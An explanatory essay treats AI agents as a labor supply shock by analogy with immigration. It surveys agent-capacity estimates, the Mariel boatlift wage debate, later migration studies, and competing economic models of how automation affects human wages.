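# AI agents as a labor supply shock: the comparison with immigration

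## How AI agents came to be described as an influx of workers

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step work on a computer with little human direction. It can read a company's files, write and run programs, send messages and work on a task for hours. Some writers describe the spread of agents as a vast influx of labor, as if millions of capable immigrants willing to work for very little were all looking for office jobs at once. Economists call a sudden rise in the number of workers a labor supply shock when it is caused by something other than higher demand for them, and they have spent decades measuring how such shocks affect people who already have jobs. If agents resemble migrants closely enough, that research bears on human wages, hiring and the share of income that goes to workers.

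### The drop-in remote worker

In *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays on where AI was heading, Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024) called the AI agent a "drop-in remote worker." Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, expected that by 2027 firms could take on such an agent much as they take on a remote employee. The agent would go through onboarding, message its colleagues on Slack, use the firm's software, and work alone for the equivalent of several weeks to finish a large project.

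No AI model on the market in mid-2024 came close to working as an employee would, and Aschenbrenner listed three changes that he thought would close the gap. He compared GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, to a smart new hire five minutes into the job who hadn't yet seen the company's documents, past conversations or code. The first change was to onboard the model by giving it all of that material to read. The second was to give it more time to think. AI models read and write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and he estimated that GPT-4 could produce a few hundred of them coherently, about what a person thinks in a few minutes. Millions of tokens would correspond to months of work. The third was for the model to learn to use a computer as people do, including joining video calls and moving between applications.

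Aschenbrenner pictured a worker rather than a better tool because of how he thought firms would adopt AI. A firm that buys an ordinary AI tool has to rearrange its work around it, which is slow and tedious. An agent that can work within the firm's existing management, chat channels and review procedures requires little rearranging. Aschenbrenner inferred that the economic value of AI might come in a jump, which he called a "sonic boom", because firms would still be busy fitting weaker models into their routines when the drop-in worker arrived. This follows only if the agent can do nearly the whole job, since a firm whose agent does nine tenths of it still has to reorganize around the last tenth. Aschenbrenner conceded a version of this for AI research, where he thought a hard-to-automate final 10 percent might delay full automation by a couple of years.

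Aschenbrenner estimated the number of agents from the supply of chips, using automated AI researchers as his case. He assumed there would be tens of millions of AI chips by 2027, each costing about $1 an hour. At OpenAI's prices at the time, a dollar bought about 33,000 tokens, so all the chips together would produce around a trillion tokens an hour. He guessed that a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour, which makes the chips' output equivalent to somewhat under 200 million people working day and night. He set aside half the chips for experiments, which left roughly 100 million. He offered this as a plausibility check, and it is only as reliable as his guess about human thought. If people think at 50 tokens a minute, the estimate doubles.

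### From new hire to immigrant

Aschenbrenner described his agent as a new hire. Other people made the explicit comparison with immigrants that circulated in 2026, and they used it for quite different purposes.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari used the comparison to raise a legal and political question. In January 2026 he told an audience at the World Economic Forum in Davos that every country would soon face an immigration crisis, and that the immigrants would be "millions of AIs that can write love poems better than us". According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), he said AI immigrants would bring benefits, for example as doctors and teachers, but would also do what critics accuse human immigrants of doing: take jobs, change the culture, and owe their loyalty elsewhere, most probably to a company or government in the United States or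 China. He doubted that these charges hold for all human immigrants but had no doubt that they would hold for AI. He then asked the leaders in the room whether their countries would recognize AIs as legal persons, able to own property and file lawsuits. He discussed jobs in only one sentence and did not estimate how many AI would take.

Tristan Harris, a former Google ethicist who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, spoke about jobs directly. He made the comparison on a podcast in November 2025, and Angelo (2026), in *AI could trigger a global jobs market collapse by 2027*, reported it for Fortune the following February. Anyone who worries that immigrants take jobs, Harris said, should worry far more about AI, which he likened to "a flood of millions of new digital immigrants" with Nobel-level ability, superhuman speed and pay below the minimum wage. Harris argued from the worry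 and did not try to show that it is well founded. A listener who believes that immigration leaves native wages about where they were could accept his comparison and come away reassured. (Harris also called AI "NAFTA 2.0", after the North American trade agreement, which is a different analogy: under a trade deal the foreign workers stay abroad and only their output arrives.)

In a July 2026 dialogue about 100 million expert immigrants, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, used the comparison to think about economic growth. Jason Crawford, who writes on the history of technological progress, objected that a one-time influx does not permanently raise the growth rate. His objection is arithmetically sound. If newcomers add 30 percent to the output of an economy that grows by 2 percent a year, growth rises sharply while they settle in, then returns to 2 percent on a base 30 percent larger.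 Even if all the newcomers were scientists, the faster growth would not last under the model that Aschenbrenner treats as standard. In that model, ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so a larger but constant number of researchers brings a burst of discovery and then a return to the old pace.

The objection can be challenged on the phrase "one-time", because the supply of agents keeps growing. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of the research group's findings, the computing capacity available for agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. Agents that do AI research could add to this by finding ways to run more agents on the same chips, which is the feedback loop at the center of Aschenbrenner's forecast. But Phil Trammell, in a July 2026 report summarized in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, argued that even millions of virtual researchers could be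 limited by how well their work can be divided, coordinated and recombined. A single arrival of 100 million experts, however talented, would make the economy richer but leave it growing at its old rate, so the case for faster growth needs both a continuing influx and research that can be divided well among millions of agents.

### Why a count of agents is not a count of workers

The 100 million in these arguments now looks plausible as a count of running programs. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the memory shipped through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million agents at once if they all used frontier models, the most capable available. Jason Li, who wrote the report, based the estimate on the supply of high-bandwidth memory, benchmarks of how fast chips serve AI models, and the cost of an hour of agent work. Memory limits how many agents a chip can serve at once because it holds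 both the model and each agent's working data. Efficient open models need less memory, so the same supply could run billions of agents, a larger difference than the fivefold range in the estimate for frontier models.

These figures measure capacity, but the chips are also needed for other uses, such as training new models and answering ordinary chatbot questions. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI computing power in 2025.

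Converting a count of agents into an equivalent number of workers takes several adjustments, some of which raise the total while others lower it. The easiest is for hours. An agent can run all 168 hours of the week and a full-time employee works about 40, so 33 million agents running nonstop would work as many hours as nearly 140 million employees. At the top of the range, the figure is above 700 million.

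The number of AI "workers" is rather arbitrary because an operator can trade copies for speed. Aschenbrenner cites an estimate by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt that an operator can replace k³ copies of a model with a single copy that runs k² times faster. If k is 5, one copy working at 25 times the speed replaces 125 copies. The number of "workers" falls by more than 99 percent and the amount of thinking per hour by 80 percent, but an employer who needs an answer quickly may still prefer the single fast copy.

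The number of people an agent can match also depends on the kind of work. A personal blog post, *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), suggests that 6.8 million agents could match 68 to 680 million people at writing code and documents, but would be no faster than people, and possibly slower, at clicking through traditional desktop software. The tenfold-to-hundredfold multiplier is rough, but some measurements support the contrast. On OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, the best agent at the time of the post succeeded 72.7 percent of the time, compared with 72.4 percent for people, while research on the same benchmark found that agents took 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps.

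Adjusting for quality could shrink the total more than any other conversion. In November 2026 Epoch AI gave six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its own staff's work. None of the six met the standard that Epoch AI sets for an employee. The test covered only one employer and one kind of work, and it provides little evidence of how useful the models are as assistants. But it is evidence against counting each of the 171 million agents as a hire.

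The economists Dingel and Neiman (2020) estimated how many jobs a remote worker of any kind could hold. In *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, they classified every US occupation by whether people could do it entirely from home, a question the pandemic had made urgent. They found that 37 percent of jobs qualify, which is some 60 million jobs in a country with roughly 160 million people at work. These jobs account for 46 percent of all wages, so they pay on average about 45 percent more than the rest. Lower-income countries have a smaller share of such jobs.

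Chicago Booth's *Does Hybrid Work, Work?* reports that Dingel and Neiman regard 37 percent as an upper bound on the share of jobs that people can plausibly do entirely from home. The figure is a looser guide to how many jobs AI could automate. Aschenbrenner equated the jobs that agents could automate with the jobs people could do remotely, but a remote job can still depend on a client's trust in a particular person, and an agent could take over a nurse's paperwork even though nurses cannot work from home.

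### What an influx does to wages, in one town

In CEPR's *How many jobs can be done at home?*, a summary of their study, Dingel and Neiman add that jobs people can do at home and jobs they cannot are probably complements. Most of the argument about wages depends on that term and a few others, which can be explained using the example of a town full of restaurants.

Suppose a town employs 1,000 cooks, and a flood in the next valley brings another 100. Demand for restaurant meals hasn't changed, so this is a labor supply shock of 10 percent. (The case economists have studied most closely is the 1980 Mariel boatlift, which brought Cuban migrants to Miami within a few months.) In a competitive market, a cook's wage is set by the marginal product, the extra output from one more worker. A fifth cook in a kitchen might add $200 worth of dinners a night, while a sixth, who has to share the same stove,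 adds $180. When every kitchen is more crowded, wages therefore fall for all the cooks, including those who were there first.

Wage elasticity is the percentage change in wages when the number of workers rises by one percent. If 10 percent more cooks lower pay by 3 percent, the elasticity is −0.3. A standard textbook model gives a similar figure. In that model, output equals K^(1/3) × L^(2/3), where K is capital (the kitchens) and L is labor. The wage is then proportional to (K/L)^(1/3), so the elasticity is −1/3 while the number of kitchens stays fixed.

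Lower wages for cooks make new restaurants more profitable, so owners build more kitchens, a response economists call capital adjustment. Once the town has 10 percent more kitchens to go with its 10 percent more cooks, the ratio of capital to labor (K/L) returns to its original level, and so does the wage. The same influx can therefore lower pay in the first year and have no effect on it by the tenth.

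The newcomers affect cooks and waiters differently. They are substitutes for cooks who make the same dishes, since more of one lowers demand for the other, but they are complements to waiters, who have more dinners to carry. An AI agent can be both a substitute and a complement in the same office. In a survey of 1,106 employed US adults that Epoch AI published with the pollster Ipsos in August 2026, one in five said that AI now does work they once handed to a coworker or contractor. AI has replaced the coworker or contractor on that task, and it may have made the person who delegates more productive. Aschenbrenner accepts the long-run version of this point for the whole economy, in which machines took over perhaps 80 percent of the labor that people did in 1800 and everybody came to do the remaining 20 percent.

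The restaurant town recovers because builders can keep up with a 10 percent rise in the number of cooks. Agents come with the chips they run on, but much of what they produce is useful only alongside laboratories, factories, shops and hospitals, and the stock of those does not grow several-fold in a year.

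## What the Mariel boatlift did to wages in Miami

On April 20, 1980, Fidel Castro announced that Cubans who wanted to go to the United States could leave from the port of Mariel. The first boats reached Florida three days later. More than 100,000 people had landed by June 3, and about 125,000 by October. Most settled in Miami, where they enlarged the labor force by 7 or 8 percent, depending on the estimate.

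Economists value the boatlift because most evidence on immigration and wages is hard to interpret. Immigrants tend to move to cities where pay is already good, so comparing cities makes immigration look better for wages than it is. Residents and firms also respond to an influx by moving, which spreads the effect across the country and makes it harder to detect in the city where the immigrants arrived. Neither problem is serious for Mariel. Cuban politics set the timing, and the boats headed for South Florida largely because many of the Cuban Americans who organized them lived there. The newcomers also arrived so fast that researchers could study wages before the city had much time to adjust. Economists call such an event a natural experiment because, although nobody designed it as a test, it comes close to assigning new workers to a city at random.

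### Card's comparison cities

Measuring the boatlift's effect requires an estimate of what would have happened in Miami without it. David Card's *The Impact of the Mariel Boatlift on the Miami Labor Market* (1989) compared Miami with Atlanta, Houston, Los Angeles and Tampa-St. Petersburg, which had large Black and Hispanic populations and economies that had grown much as Miami's had. If low-skilled workers lost ground in Miami but not in those cities, the boatlift would be the likely cause.

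Card found virtually no effect on the wages of non-Cuban workers between 1979 and 1985, and no sign that the boatlift raised unemployment among less-skilled Black workers or other non-Cubans. Even earlier Cuban immigrants, who might be expected to compete most directly with the new arrivals, saw no substantial change.

Many economists took this as evidence against the textbook model, in which more workers means lower pay until capital catches up, but the model predicts only a small fall for workers as a whole. With the elasticity of −1/3 from the restaurant town, a 7 percent rise in the labor force lowers wages by a little over 2 percent even if capital doesn't grow at all, and a drop of that size is easy to miss in a wage survey. A sharper test would look at the workers most like the newcomers. Economists have been arguing since 2015 about who those workers were and what happened to their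 wages.

### Borjas and the workers without a diploma

About 60 percent of the Marielitos, as the migrants became known, had not finished high school, compared with about a quarter of Miami's existing workers. George Borjas, in *The Wage Impact of the Marielitos* (2017), argued that any effect should therefore show up among high school dropouts, and that Card had missed it by using a broader definition of low-skilled work. The size of the shock depends heavily on the definition, as Borjas's counts show. (The second row adds together two of his groups.)

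| Group of workers in Miami | Number before the boatlift | Marielitos added | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| All workers | 659,400 | 55,700 | 8.4% |
| High school diploma or less | 363,800 | 42,600 | 11.7% |
| No high school diploma | 176,300 | 32,500 | 18.4% |
| College graduates | 124,100 | 4,200 | 3.4% |

Borjas narrowed the group further, to non-Hispanic men aged 25 to 59. His data came from the Current Population Survey, a monthly US government survey that did not record country of birth until 1994. Excluding Hispanic workers was the closest he could get to studying only people born in the United States, and it kept the Marielitos out of the average. He excluded women because many were entering paid work in those years, at rates that varied by city, which would have shifted average pay for reasons unrelated to the boatlift.

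Before 1980 these men earned about 10 percent less in Miami than similar men elsewhere in the country. By 1985 they earned about a third less, but by 1990 the gap had returned to its old size. Wages did not fall unusually for men with only a high school diploma, which Borjas took as evidence that employers do not treat the two groups as interchangeable.

Borjas also objected to Card's comparison cities. Card had chosen them partly because their employment grew like Miami's through 1984, four years after the boatlift. If the boatlift hurt Miami's job market, this method would select cities that something else had hurt about as much, and the comparison would hide the harm. Miami's employment grew by 15.3 percent between 1977 and 1980, compared with an average of 6.9 percent in Card's four cities. Borjas preferred Anaheim, Rochester, San Jose and the Nassau-Suffolk area of Long Island, where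 employment had grown at a similar pace to Miami's before the boatlift.

From 1979 to 1985 the dropouts' wages fell relative to both sets of comparison cities, by 22 percent against Card's and 35 percent against Borjas's. When Borjas tried all 123,410 possible sets of four cities, the average fall was about 25 percent. In a second file of wage data from the same survey, which covered more workers, the average fall was only about 8 percent.

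Borjas settled on a 10 to 30 percent fall in dropouts' wages. Since the number of dropouts had risen by roughly 20 percent, the implied wage elasticity is between −0.5 and −1.5. His earlier estimates, which compared groups of workers nationwide, had clustered around −0.3 to −0.4. He warned that the new figures came with many caveats.

A supply shock should hurt wages most at the start, before firms have invested, yet the fall in Miami deepened for several years. The recovery is also hard to explain, because capital adjustment can bring the average wage back to where it was but should not restore dropouts' pay relative to everyone else's while the city still has more dropouts. Borjas conceded that he could not fully explain either pattern. He also pointed out that 1980s Miami was unusual in other ways. Riots within a month of the first arrivals left 18 people dead, and the city became a center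 of the drug trade. People study Mariel partly to learn how fast wages adjust, but he concluded that it provides little evidence on that question.

### A sample of seventeen men

In the survey file that showed the largest fall in wages, Borjas's figure for Miami in 1979 is based on only 17 men. The file had about 20 such men in an average year before 1990. Most of the criticism of his study concerns the errors that such a small sample can produce.

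Giovanni Peri and Vasil Yasenov reexamined the dropouts' wages in *The Labor Market Effects of a Refugee Wave* (2015), using a method called synthetic control. The researcher chooses characteristics, such as job growth and wages, and a computer finds the weighted average of other cities that best matches Miami on them before 1980. In one average that Borjas built, Anaheim counts for 40 percent, Rochester for 20, San Diego for 18, and other cities for the rest. After 1980, the average represents Miami without the boatlift, and the difference between its wages and Miami's is the estimated effect.

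Peri and Yasenov concluded that Card had been right. Borjas used the same method and found large falls in wages. They disagree about which workers to count. Peri and Yasenov pooled men with women, kept non-Cuban Hispanics and included workers as young as 16. Borjas replied that most 16- to 18-year-olds without a diploma are still in school, that the mix of men and women was changing, and that about half of the non-Cuban Hispanics would be immigrants who had arrived during the 1980s. Those immigrants' low starting pay would lower average wages in the comparison cities and make Miami look better than it was.

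These are reasonable objections, but every exclusion makes a tiny sample smaller. When Borjas added women and adjusted for the pay gap between the sexes, his estimate of the fall in wages shrank to between 5 and 20 percent. Synthetic control also still depends on the researcher's judgment. When he changed just one matching characteristic, from cities' share of Hispanic workers to their share of Cuban workers, Los Angeles went from over half of the blend to none of it, and Newark went from nothing to 46 percent.

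Michael Clemens and Jennifer Hunt found a more damaging problem, which Clemens explained in a post for the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank. The Census Bureau had long missed many low-skilled Black men, and it improved its methods around 1980 under pressure from Congress and the courts. The share of Black men in Borjas's Miami sample jumped from one third to two thirds just as the boats arrived, and it reached 91 percent in 1985. The share fell in his preferred comparison cities, where the 1983 sample included no Black men.

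Black dropouts in Miami earned far less than other dropouts, so a sample with more of them has a lower average wage even if nobody's pay has changed. Clemens and Hunt find that between 1979 and 1985 the Black share of the sample rose by 51 percentage points more in Miami than in the comparison cities, and that the pay gap was 49 percent. Multiplying the two shows that the change in the sample alone would lower the average wage by 25 percent. In Card's broader group, everyone with a high school education or less, the same calculation gives a fall of only 2 or 3 percent. This change in the sample also explains why the effect that Borjas measured is about three times as large in one survey file as in the other, since the increase in the number of low-wage Black men is also about three times as large.

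Borjas disagreed, noting that the Black share had also risen in the 1979 data without any fall in average pay that year. When he adjusted wages for the racial pay gap, about two-thirds of the effect remained. In a second post for the Center for Global Development, Clemens answered that a single year of data on 17 men proves nothing. He added that Borjas had assumed the same racial pay gap in every city and at every education level. If the gap is allowed to differ between cities, more than half of the effect disappears. If it is also allowed to differ for dropouts, wages don't fall relative to the cities Card used for comparison. They fall by 5 to 8 percent relative to Borjas's comparison cities, but that estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

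This last correction would also erase a real effect if the boatlift had mainly hurt Black dropouts. Clemens thinks that unlikely, but the possibility deserves more weight than he gives it. The 1980 census counted 55 percent of Miami's non-Hispanic dropouts as Black, and Black dropouts were the main group of American-born workers competing with the newcomers. However, the same census figure is also evidence against Borjas's sample, which had too few Black men before the boatlift and far too many after it.

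A wage drop of 10 to 30 percent is hard to defend after this exchange. But nobody has shown that the drop was zero, as Clemens himself acknowledges, and some of the data fit a drop of 2 to 8 percent. For an 18 percent rise in the number of dropouts, that means an elasticity of about −0.1 to −0.4, a range that includes the textbook −1/3. The surviving records are not enough to tell whether the boatlift had no effect on wages or lowered them about as much as the simple model predicts.

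### How a city can absorb new workers

If wages fell only slightly, something must have offset the arrival of tens of thousands of workers. Some residents may have left Miami, and other people may have decided not to move there. The migrants also spent money in the city, which created jobs. Ethan Lewis, an economist then at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, tested two further explanations in *How Did the Miami Labor Market Absorb the Mariel Immigrants?* (2004).

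One possible explanation, for which Lewis found little sign, is that the city changed what it made. A city with a sudden surplus of sewing machine operators can keep their wages roughly where they were by expanding its clothing industry, because factories that sell to the whole country can hire many more operators without driving down the price of shirts. After the boatlift, though, Miami's mix of manufacturing industries developed much as it did in similar cities.

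The other explanation is that firms changed how they worked. An employer who can easily find clerks and machine operators has less reason to buy equipment that replaces them. Lewis found that Miami's industries used methods that relied more on low-skilled labor, and that computers spread more slowly in its workplaces than in comparable cities. The evidence is indirect, since the riots and the city's other troubles could also have discouraged investment. Firms can adjust to a larger workforce by buying more equipment, like the restaurant owners who build more kitchens, but they can also choose different equipment. In Miami, some firms may have adjusted by buying fewer computers than they otherwise would have.

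### Soviet mathematicians

Mathematics departments had no such room to adjust when the Soviet Union collapsed and several hundred of its mathematicians moved to the United States. Borjas and Kirk Doran studied this migration in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012). Soviet mathematics had developed largely apart from the West and was strong in some fields and weak in others, so they could compare Americans whose specialties overlapped heavily with the émigrés' to Americans whose specialties did not.

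American mathematicians whose fields overlapped with the émigrés' published less after 1992. More of them moved to lower-ranked universities or stopped publishing, and fewer wrote highly cited papers. The émigrés' own papers roughly made up for the loss, but there was no evidence that they greatly increased the total output of American mathematics, probably because the number of university posts and journal pages barely grew. Extra cooks lead to extra restaurants because diners pay for the meals, but new theorems don't bring in money to hire more professors.

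The study measures publications and careers and does not estimate wages directly. It does show that newcomers can displace incumbents with the same skills, even when almost everyone involved is exceptionally able. Mathematicians learn from each other's work, and the Americans gained colleagues who knew things they did not, but any benefit from this was too small to outweigh the competition for posts.

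### The surge of 2021 to 2024

A much larger and more recent influx had gentler effects. Between 2021 and 2024, about 6.5 million migrants entered the United States outside the usual legal pathways, adding at least 2 percent to the population. Hunt, who had worked with Clemens on Mariel, studied this surge with Madeline Zavodny and Pia Orrenius. They estimate that it raised the wages of US-born workers by 0.9 percent and left their employment rates unchanged, according to *The economic legacy of the Biden immigration surge* (Brown 2026, Axios). Each additional migrant added about 0.4 jobs.

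Average wages still fell, according to Brookings' *How the migration surge reshaped local economies*. Alvarez (2026), in *Biden-Era Migration Surge Boosts U.S. Economy, Study Finds*, puts the fall at up to 1.5 percent and attributes part of it to many newcomers taking low-paid jobs. The two results are compatible because the average includes the newcomers' pay. If 100 people earn $1,000 a week and two newcomers arrive who earn $500, the average drops by 1 percent without anyone taking a pay cut. But if the first 100 also get a 0.9 percent raise, the average hardly moves, so a 1.5 percent fall needs a further explanation. The newcomers may have been a larger share of the workforce in the cities where they settled, or earlier immigrants, who are their closest substitutes, may have lost pay.

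Orrenius told reporters she was surprised not to find more harm to US-born workers, and suggested that migrants and natives complement each other, with each making the other more productive. Zavodny stressed that the migrants arrived as the economy was recovering from the pandemic, when restaurants, hotels and builders could not find enough staff. A strong recovery makes an influx easy to absorb, so the same number of people arriving in a recession might have had a different effect.

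Denver is the exception. Alvarez reports that wages of US-born workers fell there in the short term. Texas and Arizona gave about 125,000 migrants free bus rides to six cities, and Denver received the most for its size. The bus program resembles Mariel more than the rest of the surge does, because politicians strongly influenced where the migrants went and the numbers rose quickly. Elsewhere, fewer Americans moved to the cities that were taking in many migrants, which spread the effects across the country.

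### What a forecaster can take from Miami

A forecaster applying this evidence to AI agents first has to decide which workers compete with them. The same 55,700 people increased Miami's labor supply by 8 percent overall and by 18 percent among workers without a diploma. An estimate for white-collar workers could likewise combine a much larger shock to junior programmers or translators with a gain for people who direct the agents.

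A forecaster also needs to assume how long adjustment takes, and these cases give little guidance. By Borjas's estimate, wages in Miami recovered within ten years, but Card found no drop to recover from. American mathematics departments never created the posts that would have absorbed the newcomers. All of these influxes were also small compared with the projections for agents, and the Mariel boatlift ended after a few months. An elasticity estimated from an 18 percent rise in the number of workers may not hold when the number doubles, let alone when it keeps doubling.

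## Whether an influx of AI workers would lower human wages

The influxes in the immigration studies were too small to show what happens when a workforce doubles or grows tenfold, so forecasters have to use models. Their forecasts range from wages too low to live on to wages far higher than today's. They differ mostly because of a few assumptions about how quickly the supply of other equipment can grow to match the new workers, how closely AI resembles a human worker, and whether land or energy runs short.

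### Barnett's model

Matthew Barnett set out the pessimistic case in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, a 2025 essay for Epoch AI. He defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as technology that can replace people in all work, including physical work and jobs that don't exist yet. An office agent needs to do much less than that. He argued that if AGI can do whatever a worker does, deploying it on a large scale is equivalent to a massive increase in the labor supply.

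His model is a version of the one behind the restaurant town:

Y = A × L^a × K^b

L and K are again labor and capital, but L now includes AI as well as people. Y is total output, and A is productivity, or how much output can be produced with the available technology from a given amount of labor and capital. The exponents a and b measure how strongly output responds to each input, so if a is 0.6, 1 percent more labor raises output by about 0.6 percent.

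The wage equals labor's marginal product, which in this model is a × A × L^(a−1) × K^b. Since a is less than 1, the exponent on L is negative and more labor means a lower wage, while more capital or better technology raises it. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.4, the model gives these results:

| Change in the economy | Change in the wage |
|---|---|
| 7% more labor, same capital | −2.7% |
| Twice the labor, same capital | −24% |
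| Ten times the labor, same capital | −60% |
| Twice the labor and twice the capital | none |
| Twice the labor and capital, with land fixed (exponents 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1) | −6.7% |

In proportion to the workforce, the increase in the top row is about the size of the Mariel boatlift. The United States has about 160 million workers, so an increase of that proportion would require AI equivalent to 11 million workers, and a tenfold rise would require AI equivalent to more than 1.4 billion. In the tenfold case, the country's output roughly quadruples, but each person's wage falls by more than half.

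Barnett thought the short-run danger was that AGI would multiply faster than the capital it works with. The world's computing power routinely doubles within a few years, while doubling the American railroad network would take years of planning and permits. But a shortage of capital also makes capital very profitable. With a tenfold increase in labor, the return on an extra factory or road roughly quadruples, which gives investors a strong incentive to build more. Barnett accepted that AGI could speed up construction and research, so that capital and technology grow along with labor, and he considered it plausible that wages would hold up or even rise for many years.

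Barnett is pessimistic about wages in the long run because investment cannot increase some inputs, such as land. The small loss in the bottom row of the table recurs each time labor and capital double, so after ten doublings the wage has halved. Productivity would have to rise by about 7 percent per doubling to prevent this. Barnett argued that productivity can't keep growing forever, because even 1 percent growth a year for 30,000 years would multiply it by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once innovation slows, a growing AI workforce pushes wages down, as population growth did before the Industrial Revolution, when farmland was scarce.

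In the past, hunger put a floor under wages. If pay fell below subsistence, people died, and the smaller workforce earned more. AGI would remove that floor because wages could fall to the cost of running an AI, which might be less than the cost of feeding a person.

Barnett put the chance that human wages fall below subsistence at about 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within 100. These estimates are his judgment, since the model doesn't produce probabilities. He took into account laws that protect human jobs, customers who prefer to deal with people, and a period in which few would trust AI to manage or govern.

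His forecast was about wages, and he expected that people could still live well on investments, government payments and charity. In October 2025 he and two colleagues at Mechanize, a company that wants to bring about full automation as soon as possible, published *Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025). It likens humanity's future to Qatar, where migrants make up about 94 percent of the workforce and citizens enjoy generous pensions. Qatar exports a lot of natural gas, so its migrants are only part of the reason its citizens are rich. The comparison also depends on the state sharing the income, but Qatar excludes its migrant workers from most welfare benefits.

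### Why wages rose as the workforce grew

In *What About The Horses?*, Maxwell Tabarrok (2025) replied that the supply of labor has already grown enormously over the past few centuries, as population growth, cities, and better transport and communications brought vastly more workers into competition with each other. If only the labor supply had changed, wages would have collapsed under Barnett's model, but they rose enormously. Tabarrok at first gave much of the credit to specialization and trade, but came to think the main reason was that capital and technology had grown faster than the workforce. He expected people to do even better as AI speeds up innovation, because AI is a much less close substitute for human workers than other humans are.

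History shows that a growing workforce does not have to lower wages, but past growth was slow. The world's population has risen about eightfold since 1800, or by less than 1 percent a year, so builders and inventors had generations to keep up with it. The supply of AI agents is growing far faster.

Tabarrok's stronger objection is to treating AI and people as the same input. Two kinds of worker are perfect substitutes only if they trade off at the same rate in every task, so an AI that replaces ten programmers would also have to replace ten mechanics and ten piano teachers. If the AI can do the work of a thousand programmers but only two economists, a person who takes over some of the economics frees it for programming, and total output rises. He argued that horses had nothing to specialize in because engines were better by a similar margin at everything horses did. Horses also couldn't operate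 the new machines, whereas a farmer could drive a tractor.

He conceded that producing more does not guarantee higher pay, because the price of what people produce may fall faster than their output rises. He expected demand to prevent this in most cases. When a service becomes nearly free, as web search did, people spend the savings on things that still need human work, such as restaurant meals and health care. His worst case was moderately expensive robots with human-like intelligence, which would take many jobs without adding much to innovation or income.

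A formal result also supports the optimists. Digitopoly's *An old result on automation and wages* (2019) quotes a theoretical paper showing that, under assumptions its authors consider plausible, new technology raises average wages if machines and other investment goods become cheaper relative to consumer goods. Cheaper chips fit this condition. Because the result concerns the average, some groups of workers could still lose.

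### Comparative advantage

The economics blogger Noah Smith (2024) argues in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that people could still have well-paid work even if AI is better than they are at everything. His argument relies on comparative advantage, the principle that each producer should do the work for which it gives up the least. A venture capitalist who types faster than any secretary still hires one, because typing would take time away from making deals.

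Smith applied this to medicine. In the example, one gigaflop of computing power lets an AI hold a doctor's appointment worth $1,000, while a human doctor's appointment is worth $200. If the same gigaflop could do $2,000 worth of electrical engineering, using it for the appointment loses $1,000, so the AI should do the engineering and the human should see the patient. Smith added that in a society made rich by AI, patients might pay the doctor very well.

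This argument works only if something limits the amount of AI without also limiting people. Computing power is such a limit, since human brains don't run on chips, but energy and land are not, because people need them too. Horses disappeared from cities partly because the land and care they required had become more valuable in other uses. If the owners of AI bid up the price of energy until people couldn't afford food, comparative advantage would not protect them. Smith reposted the essay on his blog, Noahpinion, in 2026, stressing that he had called good jobs possible rather than guaranteed. He also said the argument supported some legal limit on the energy and land that data centers use.

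Many technologists told Smith that computing power would become too cheap for any of this to matter. He answered that a richer society will keep finding valuable uses for it, so its price will stay high. That is an assumption about demand, and the human doctor's pay in his example depends on it. An appointment with the AI, which uses a gigaflop of computing power, is worth $1,000 to the patient, and one with the human doctor is worth $200. If the value of the gigaflop's best alternative use falls to $900, the patient can pay that much for the AI appointment and come out $100 ahead, so the human doctor can charge no more than $100. If it falls to $800, she can charge nothing. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) derives a general version of this result, in which wages converge to the cost of the computing power that could do the same work.

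Barnett replied that comparative advantage guarantees gains from trade but no particular wage. A person and an AI can both benefit from specializing even if the person earns too little to buy food. Smith and Barnett are closer on this point than they seem, since Smith's conditions are meant to specify when the wage would be good. In a June 2026 conversation with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised the possibility that dealing with people could also cost more than the trade is worth. Firms may come to organize production around AIs that think thousands of times faster than people, and a human anywhere in the process could slow down the rest.

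### When wages rise and when they fall

In *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* (2025), Trammell worked out which assumptions imply that wages would rise and which imply that they would fall. He considered a world in which machines can make everything people consume, using inputs that cost less than human labor does now. Almost any model implies that output would then soar and that labor's share of it would shrink. Wages depend on both, so they could rise or fall.

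The effect on human wages depends partly on returns to scale, which describe how output changes when all labor and capital double. Output doubles under constant returns, less than doubles under decreasing returns, and more than doubles under increasing returns.

| | Machines still complement people a little | Machines are perfect substitutes for people |
|---|---|---|
| Decreasing returns | uncertain | wages fall |
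| Constant returns | wages rise | uncertain |
| Increasing returns | wages rise | wages rise |

One of Trammell's examples shows how wages can rise while labor's share of output falls sharply. Output equals (√M + √L)², where M is the effective quantity of machines and L is the quantity of labor. With one unit of each, output is 4 and the wage is 2, so workers receive half of output. With 100 units of machines, output is 121 and the wage is 11. The wage has risen more than fivefold, but workers' share has fallen to 9 percent.

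Trammell compares the arrival of robots to growth in the human population, assuming that robots are perfect substitutes for human workers and returns are constant. Wages stay the same if other capital keeps pace, which depends on how much capital it takes to build a robot. When robots are expensive, it pays to invest in equipment for existing workers instead, so wages are higher than they would be with cheap robots. In a version of the model where capital's exponent in the production function is 0.4, halving the capital needed per robot lowers the wage by 24 percent.

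People often ask why anyone would hire them if a robot could do their job for the price of a kilowatt-hour. Trammell answers that electricity that could produce so much would itself become expensive. The worry is justified for a single occupation, since an influx of robot cooks would lower both meal prices and cooks' pay. But if the whole economy expands together, demand for everything else also grows, and wages need not fall unless something such as land is in short supply.

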